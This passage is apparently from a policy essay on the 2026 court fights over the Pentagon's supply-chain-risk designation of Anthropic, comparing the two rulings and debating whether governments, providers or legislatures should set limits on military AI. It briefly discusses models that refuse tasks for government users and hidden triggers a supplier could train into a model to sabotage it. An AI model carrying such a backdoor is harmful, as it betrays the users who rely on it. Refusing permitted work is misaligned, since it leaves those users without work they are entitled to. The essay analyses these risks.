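Hegseth's earlier offer to drop the threat if Anthropic signed a contract is also hard to reconcile with the lawyers' argument that Anthropic might poison a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If Anthropic might do that, its signature would not have reduced the risk. Fear of secret sabotage was therefore probably not the reason for the ultimatum. More likely, the department wanted a supplier that had agreed to every lawful use, so that nobody could later dispute whether the contract allowed one.

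### Two statutes with similar wording

Hegseth used two laws that protect government computer systems against tampering by suppliers. Congress assigned challenges under each law to a different court, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. Seemingly small differences in the laws' wording matter to the outcome.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
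| What that party may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, plus extracting data, with "otherwise manipulate" in place of "otherwise subvert" |
| What the law protects | National security systems | A wider class of information technology |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it beforehand | Required beforehand, unless urgent security needs justify a delay |
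| Milder measures | The secretary must find that none is reasonably available | The same |
| Which court decides | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

### The California judgment

On 26 March, Judge Lin blocked the measures before her with a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a court decides the case. She restored the situation as it was on the morning of 27 February. The department could still stop using Claude and choose another supplier by any lawful means.

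On 27 August the judge decided most of the case for Anthropic without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. She held that Section 3252 covers hidden attacks, such as malicious code, but does not cover a company's open insistence on a contract term. The government had asked her to infer that Anthropic might turn to sabotage because it had argued in public and one executive had asked a question, but she found no reasonable basis for that inference. She noted that many of the Pentagon's technology suppliers could try to slip something into an update, and that being stubborn or asking awkward questions does not make a supplier a potential adversary.

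The judge also found that the department had skipped important safeguards. Its own rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, although he was the official negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth said that no milder measure would be enough, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. An obvious option was to remove Claude through ordinary procurement, especially since Anthropic had offered to help.

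She concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The supply-chain concern appeared in the record only after the quarrel became public. Shortly before Hegseth called Anthropic a danger to national defence, he had threatened to use a law against it that is meant for companies essential to national defence. By April the White House was discussing cooperation with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which seems unlikely if officials believed the company might sabotage its own software.

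The judge also held that the government should have warned Anthropic and heard its reply before acting, because the company could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to deployed models. She pointed out that future models created no emergency, since the department decides when to install them. But she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

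### The D.C. Circuit's decision

In the other case, the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under Section 4713 while it considered Anthropic's challenge. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war. According to MeriTalk, the two April positions meant that Anthropic was excluded from Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work. The later judgments appear to have left that division in place.

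At the argument in May, two of the three judges seemed more interested in whether anyone can predict what a language model will do than in sabotage. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work." Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, sharply criticised Hegseth's decision and saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic.

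The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic on 25 September. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk the statute covers. The court gave three main reasons. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to block actions the company wants to prevent. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. And the recent dispute over an operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

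None of these reasons requires Anthropic to have access to a running system, because trained restrictions come with the weights and Anthropic chooses what to train into each later version before handing it over. On this reasoning, the department could still exclude Claude even if the declarations that there is no kill switch are true.

The majority treated the constitutional claims very differently than Judge Lin did. It found that the department had told Anthropic promptly about the exclusion and given it a fair chance to respond. It also held that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not to punish it for supporting AI regulation.

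Part of the difference arises because the courts were reviewing different actions. Judge Lin was also reviewing the president's order to the whole government and the ban on contractors' private dealings, which are difficult to explain as caution about military software. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only an exclusion from the department's supply chain, which a buyer can more easily justify by pointing to a failed negotiation. The courts also had to apply different definitions, one referring to "any person" and the other to "an adversary", and a well-meaning American company fits the first much more easily than the second.

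Judge Lin and the majority did disagree about some of the facts. She thought an executive's question had led to nothing and that Amodei had cleared it up, while the majority thought the dispute had left the military uncertain. Her reading seems better supported, since nobody contests Amodei's assurance. The only refusal she described in detail, the CDC episode, involved the commercial model. It shows that Anthropic's training can accidentally obstruct a government user, but it is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic built to refuse less.

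Judge Henderson dissented. The doubt she had raised in May, about the lack of malice, concerns the meaning of "otherwise manipulate" in Section 4713, a phrase that ends a list beginning with sabotage and malicious additions. Lawyers often argue that the earlier items in a list limit the meaning of the last, and on that reading the law covers only hostile tampering. But if "manipulate" simply means to control or adjust, the law also covers a supplier who openly trains a model to refuse certain tasks.

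### The request for a rehearing

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its decision when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. Anthropic's April brief also cites the Oxford English Dictionary's entries for "malice", "manipulation" and "sabotage", alongside a Senate report on the law. Dictionaries alone probably won't settle the question, because the ordinary meaning of "manipulate" ranges from operating a machine to deceiving a person.

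The ruling also worries other suppliers. The technology industry association CCIA complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct now count as a supply-chain risk and that contractors can't tell where the limit is. CCIA is not neutral, since it supported Anthropic in court and its members sell to the government. But its worry is reasonable, because every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, and any of those refusals could stop a task that an official wants done.

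Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the department, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) faults Judge Lin for giving too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. His argument is weaker because the undisputed evidence shows that Anthropic had reserved only a contractual right, not practical control.

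On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court (en banc). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the advance notice that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Judge Lin's. The court had not decided by 20 November, and the exclusion stands until it acts. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it reversed decisions that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but they show that the full court is willing to overrule its panels on questions of this kind.

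### Who has to trust whom

Anthropic's evidence in the litigation was that it could neither see nor stop what the customer did with its model. That is a good defence against a charge of planning sabotage, but it means the usage policy can prevent mass surveillance only if the customer is honest. A provider that sells to a customer with secrets could keep the power to monitor and stop its use of the model, but the customer would then have to trust the provider not to misuse that power, and an army may refuse to buy on those terms.

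There is a middle option, because a provider can monitor how its model is used without having the power to stop that use. The software around Claude Gov already scored prompts for risk, and Anthropic lacked only access to the scores. The department could have agreed to send a monthly count of high-risk prompts to Anthropic, or to an inspector both sides trusted. A count can't switch anything off in the middle of a battle, so it would not have created the danger that Michael first described. The department might still have refused in order to keep its totals secret, but that would have been an objection to disclosure rather than to a veto.

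Disclosure would also help with the complaint about unpredictability. Unexpected refusals endanger people, but a commander can plan around a known limit. If Claude Gov reliably declined to choose targets without a person's approval, and Anthropic said so in the documentation, the department could use another system for that task and keep Claude for translation and logistics. Disclosure would not have satisfied Hegseth, though, because he knew what the two restrictions were and wanted them removed.

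The department's agreement with OpenAI suggests that a supplier's power to interfere was not its main concern. OpenAI says it controls its safety stack, so it could block a request during an operation, which Anthropic could not do. If the third step of the department's argument were enough by itself, OpenAI would be the greater supply-chain risk. The department may have secured rights over the stack in text that the public hasn't seen. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". If he was right, the layer would neither protect anyone nor threaten an operation.

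The clearest known difference is that OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" term. The department seems to have cared more about which side had the final say under the contract than about which side could interrupt the service. That is consistent with the D.C. Circuit's view that the department excluded Anthropic over a contract term, but it fits poorly with a law about tampering.

### Control over the next version

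A provider that cannot access installed models still decides what goes into the next version. Both courts recognised this influence but gave it different weight. Judge Lin thought the department could protect itself by testing each version and refusing any it disliked. The majority in Washington considered the restrictions that Anthropic builds into its models to be part of the risk.

Suppose Anthropic trains the next Claude Gov to refuse bulk profiling of Americans. The department tests the new version on sample tasks, notices the refusals and keeps using the old one, which works as before. The department still has every function it had, and Anthropic has only declined to supply an improved version of one. Any supplier can do that with a product it has not yet sold, so "operational veto" is a poor description of this power.

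The comparison no longer holds if the department can't tell what it is getting. Suppose a new version has a fault that appears in one relevant request out of 10,000. If testers try 5,000 such requests, the chance that they see the fault at least once is 1 − 0.9999^5,000, or about 39%. With 50,000 requests, the chance is more than 99%. Testing can therefore find most accidental faults if the department does enough of it, and an openly announced refusal will show up within a few tries. But the department wants new models within thirty days of their release, which leaves less time for testing and adds to the risk it complains about.

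Deliberate sabotage is harder to catch. Someone could tie a hidden behaviour to a code word or a rare combination of circumstances that testers would never think to try, and no practical number of ordinary prompts would reveal it. The government is right that this danger exists, but it exists with any supplier, and with open models the department downloads and runs itself. Anthropic's public objections are also weak evidence that it plans sabotage, since a company with that aim would do better to sign the contract and keep quiet.

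Influence over future versions gives the provider some control, but it helps little in enforcing a usage policy. It doesn't let the provider see how the customer uses the current model or stop that use. A new restriction takes effect only if the customer chooses to install it. After the September ruling, a provider that openly builds in such restrictions also risks exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, and one that hid them would be committing the sabotage that Congress wrote both laws to prevent.

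## Who should decide the limits

The courts ruled on two procurement statutes and did not have to say who should set limits on a model that a customer runs privately. Three candidates have serious defenders: the customer (if it is a lawful government), the provider, and a legislature. The party that sets a limit need not be the one that enforces it.

### The case for the lawful customer

The Trump administration and its supporters argue from three premises:

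1. Decisions about war and intelligence belong with people who answer to the public for them.
2. An elected government answers to the public, while a supplier answers to its owners.
3. Once the military depends on a supplier, the supplier's conditions can become control over operations.

They conclude that the government should decide how to use a model, within the law, and that a company should sell on those terms or not at all.

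The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, describes an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" from the democratic process to the people who carry out a mission. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that missions depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year. The America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that operational control can't rest with a "private permission structure". Thayer, one of its fellows, objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

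The main problem with the first premise is that officials often answer to a different public from the one that bears the consequences. Israeli voters can remove the government whose defence ministry reportedly stored Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, but Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot. Defenders of the premise can reply that Microsoft doesn't answer to those Palestinians either, and that the law of armed conflict binds governments and commanders far more directly than it binds a software company. This reply shows that a company has no better claim to decide, but it doesn't give the people under surveillance any say.

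Secrecy weakens the second premise, because voters can't judge what they never learn about. The privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights. Like most such documents, the memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz give separate assessments. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds the memorandum's emphasis on accountable commanders sensible and close to the Biden policy it replaced, but says such a system works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances. He doubts that this White House does. The administration's defenders can answer that members of Congress and inspectors with clearances can see what voters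 can't, and that companies keep secrets too. That is a fair answer if those overseers get the information.

The government can avoid dependence by buying from several companies, which the memorandum also orders. A defender would reply that if every leading supplier insisted on the same limit, the companies would have made a rule that nobody voted for. This could happen, but in 2026 the Pentagon had no difficulty finding suppliers that accepted "all lawful uses".

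The memorandum also goes further than the argument requires. Read literally, it would rule out any arrangement in which a company hosts the model, since the host can disable it, and also OpenAI's arrangement, since OpenAI says it fully controls a safety stack that can block requests. But agencies may satisfy the policy "through contractual clauses or other means", so a promise not to interfere may be enough.

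### The case for the provider

Anthropic did not claim that a company should run military operations. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, professed a deep belief in using AI to defend democracies, and listed the military work that Claude was already doing. The argument for letting a provider set some limits also has three premises:

1. The provider knows where its model is unreliable.
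2. A company need not sell its product for every purpose.
3. The law has not caught up with what AI makes possible, so a supplier's refusal may be the only limit for now.

The brief that Anthropic (2026) filed in the D.C. Circuit lists supporters including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Employees of Anthropic's rivals are unlikely to have wanted to protect its sales.

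The military may know more than the provider about how a model performs in the field. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests the Maven system identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow, compared with 84% for human analysts. Anthropic, by contrast, had never tested Claude for the two uses it refused. Anthropic can reply that a careful manufacturer doesn't sell a product for an untested use.

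But a lack of testing justifies a warning more clearly than a ban. When a drug company warns doctors that it hasn't tested a medicine on children, they may still lawfully prescribe it to children. Unreliability also supports Anthropic's limit on weapons better than its limit on surveillance. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes in choosing targets, but it would also make mass surveillance more effective. The surveillance limit therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on how well Claude works.

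Pentagon officials objected on practical grounds to Anthropic selling for some purposes only, saying its limits had too many grey areas for the military to work with, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*. The reply is that "lawful" has grey areas too, and a buyer who finds the terms unclear can negotiate better wording or go elsewhere. The buyer's freedom to leave is as important as the seller's freedom to refuse. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supported Anthropic in court, but its *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Hwang and Roland, 2026) acknowledged that Congress had given the department substantial power to deal with supply-chain risks. A company's freedom to refuse a sale also doesn't entitle it to build in a secret switch and use it later.

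The claim that the law is out of date is strongest for surveillance. Axios notes that the Pentagon can already collect information such as social media posts and concealed-carry permits under rules written without AI in mind. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, told the D.C. Circuit that existing law doesn't adequately protect people in the United States when agencies apply AI to this kind of data. In October, 17 former national security officials, including former intelligence director Avril Haines, supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) quotes their complaint that the Pentagon never explained why it should be able to conduct mass domestic surveillance.

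Congress may have left a gap in the law on purpose, and a company that fills it applies its own morals to everyone. Another company might refuse to help with border enforcement or a vaccination campaign. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a refusal binds only the company that makes it, since the government can use another model or do the work without AI. A supplier's refusal is easier to justify because it has little effect, and would be harder to justify if only one or two companies could supply a capable model.

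### The case for legislatures

Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the authority to set these limits belongs with Congress. The Office of Sen. Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a summary of her bill, argues that law should anticipate technological change as well as keep up with it. The premises of this view are:

1. Suppliers' terms differ, so the limits on an agency depend on whose model it buys.
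2. Suppliers can bargain their terms away.
3. A statute binds the agencies it covers whatever model they use, and voters can remove the people who wrote it.

Differences between suppliers' terms can be useful for products like office software, where the buyer bears most of the consequences. Buyers can choose the terms that suit them, and a company with strict terms can show that a customer can live with them. But a resident whom an agency profiles has no say in its choice of supplier, so her protection shouldn't shrink because the agency moved from ChatGPT to Gemini.

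Congress also bargains over limits on military AI, which it usually puts in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also covers water projects and forests, so members could trade away a limit on AI for something unrelated. But anyone can read the bill before the vote, while the public still can't read most of OpenAI's contract or Google's.

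The most serious objection is that the executive branch decides what a statute means in practice. The Washington Examiner's *Binders won’t stop bullets* observes that after Congress passes such a law, the work that gives it meaning "happens quietly inside the executive branch months later". Responsible Statecraft similarly criticizes a bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand that would let a Pentagon under secretary approve "high consequence" uses. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations against Anthropic's limits, currently holds that post. Even a statute that the executive branch reads loosely still gives Congress, an inspector and sometimes a court a standard to apply, which a supplier's policy does not.

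### What Congress has proposed

Some duties are already law. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that last year's act requires the department to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives its review process for an autonomous weapon. The department must also develop a standard way to assess its AI models by June 2027 and finish assessing its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a secret surveillance project with forty analysts could fall outside the requirement. Dozens of new models will probably appear before the first assessments are due.

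The bills of 2026 would go much further.

| Proposal | Main limits or duties | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Bans AI in nuclear launch decisions, in tracking people in the United States, and in lethal force without human judgment; the defence secretary could waive the last ban | Separate Senate bill; the Senate's NDAA draft took up all three bans |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Audits of high-consequence uses, and a ban on AI in nuclear targeting | Separate Senate bill |
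| RAIDA Act (Coons and Reed) | Testing and human responsibility for autonomous weapons and AI in targeting | Main basis of the Senate's NDAA draft |
| HALO Act (Schiff) | A designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements | In committee |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act (Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs) | Human judgment in decisions to use lethal force | Introduced in the House on 17 July |
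| Senate's NDAA draft | The three bans above, testing, and a record of AI failures | Reported by committee on 16 June |
| House's NDAA | Incident reporting, and a new policy on autonomous weapons within a year | Passed by the House on 22 July |

The Senate draft is the most important of these because Republicans accepted a largely Democratic text into a bill that Congress passes every year. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would require weapons to record how they selected targets and to let an operator intervene. The draft would also endorse lethal autonomous weapons in general, so it is less strict than Anthropic's policy.

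Accounts of its surveillance clause differ. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Just Security says it covers "certain" domestic surveillance, and Liang finds it less specific than the other Democratic proposals. It is also unclear whether the weapons ban could be waived. Just Security stresses that the Senate dropped Slotkin's waiver, but Basumallik and colleagues note that the draft doesn't specify whether the waiver in the department's existing directive would survive.

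The House text leaves more to the Pentagon. In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the House's earlier draft for not strengthening human control over autonomous weapons. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026) announced the separate House bill, which addresses that gap and has sponsors from both parties.

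On 8 December, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the final NDAA. None of its limits is law until Congress passes the bill and the president signs it. Negotiators can weaken or drop a provision from either chamber, so the summer drafts are a poor guide to the final wording.

Just Security found five kinds of safeguard across the Senate bills. All five concern the department's conduct, such as how it tests systems and trains operators, rather than suppliers' usage policies. A statutory ban would still narrow every contract term that allows "any lawful use". If the Senate's surveillance clause became law, it could therefore give Google's contract a binding limit that Google did not obtain in negotiation.

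### Four customers

For a democratic military, the legislature has the best claim to set the limits, and commanders have the best claim to apply them. A provider may refuse to sell for certain uses if it states those uses before the sale. If the provider and the military disagree about what the policy means, the provider shouldn't be able to stop the model during a battle, because soldiers and civilians could die before anyone settled the dispute. Where Congress has not yet acted, as with AI analysis of purchased data, a provider's stated refusal is a reasonable stopgap.

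An authoritarian police force can use a model to suppress dissent and still comply with an "any lawful use" term, because its government can make dissent a crime. If the authority to set limits depends on accountability, neither the police force nor a legislature controlled by the ruler has it. The provider should refuse to supply such a customer, and the legislature in the provider's own country should back the refusal with export controls. Just Security suggests the spyware controls that followed abuses of Pegasus, a product of the Israeli firm NSO Group, as a possible model for military AI.

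Export controls would bind all of a country's suppliers, including those willing to make the sale. But governments tend to exempt their allies, so a provider still needs its own standards. Both kinds of limit have to take effect before delivery, and neither helps if the police can download an equally good open model.

A hospital can't test a model as thoroughly as the Pentagon can, so the provider's knowledge counts for more. If the provider knows that its model sometimes gets children's doses wrong, it can reasonably require a clinician to check them. The legislature should decide who may see patients' records, and the hospital should decide how to treat its patients within those rules. The hospital's own auditors and the health regulator can check that clinicians review the doses, so the provider doesn't need to read confidential records. If clinicians aren't reviewing the doses, the provider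 should give the hospital time to switch systems before ending access.

The hardest case is a foreign government that fears being cut off. Suppose a European ministry runs an American model to process asylum claims. Its country's parliament should set the limits, by the same reasoning that favours Congress setting them for the Pentagon. But the American government can override both the ministry and the provider. In June 2026 it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from all users, including Americans, whether or not they had broken a usage policy.

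The ministry could reasonably demand that no company be able to disable a system that ministry staff depend on. The White House demands the same for American agencies, so it can't easily call the demand suspicious when it comes from an ally. The provider would then lose its power to stop misuse, so the ministry should offer it another safeguard against misuse, such as inspections by a body that answers to the parliament.

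### Checking use without a veto

An inspector could have access to the logs but not the controls, and so could not interfere with an operation. NSPM-11 seems compatible with this. It restricts companies' ability to disable or change a system, and it defines "controllability" partly as the ability to monitor how a system operates and what results it produces, so agencies that follow it should have records to inspect.

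The inspector could read a small random sample of the requests. In the earlier example, an agency mixed three million profiling requests with ten million legitimate ones. If the inspector drew twenty requests at random, the chance that at least one came from the profiling programme would be 1 − (10/13)^20, or more than 99%. On average, between four and five would, enough similar requests to give the inspector a reason to ask what they were for. A small project would be much harder to find this way.

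Several proposals contain pieces of such a system. Gillibrand's bill would require audit mechanisms for high-consequence uses, and its text lists deception and evasion of safeguards among the worrying model behaviours to report. Schiff's HALO Act would add whistleblower protection and detailed records for later review, according to Developments Today's *New Legislation Targets Autonomous Weapons*. The Senate's NDAA draft would assign realistic testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, although Liang notes that the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Just Security's comparison of the Senate bills does not describe an outside auditor with a security clearance who could check a customer's use against a supplier's policy.

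An inspector also needs a rule worth checking. Axios reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a "five-second rule" to keep people from rubber-stamping AI-recommended strikes. Timestamps would make it easy to audit. But at five seconds each, one officer could approve 1,000 targets in 83 minutes, about as many as American forces struck on the first day in Iran. An inspector would learn more from how often officers rejected a target and what evidence they opened before deciding.

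The Pentagon's inspector general is the obvious candidate because the office has cleared staff and must report to Congress. It could check compliance with both the law and the contract, and tell the provider only whether the department had kept its promises. The provider could then decide whether to renew, without learning any secrets or interfering with a running system. But the law lets the defence secretary block investigations involving intelligence or operational plans, as long as Congress is told. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general.

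Britain's inspectors are more independent of the agencies they oversee. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge whose security-cleared staff inspect how the intelligence services use their surveillance powers. In 2019 the commissioner found that MI5, the domestic security service, had handled some of its data unlawfully. He learned of the problem because MI5 reported it, years after people inside the service had first noticed it. A similar body for AI would need to draw its own samples from the logs so that it did not have to rely on the agency to report problems.
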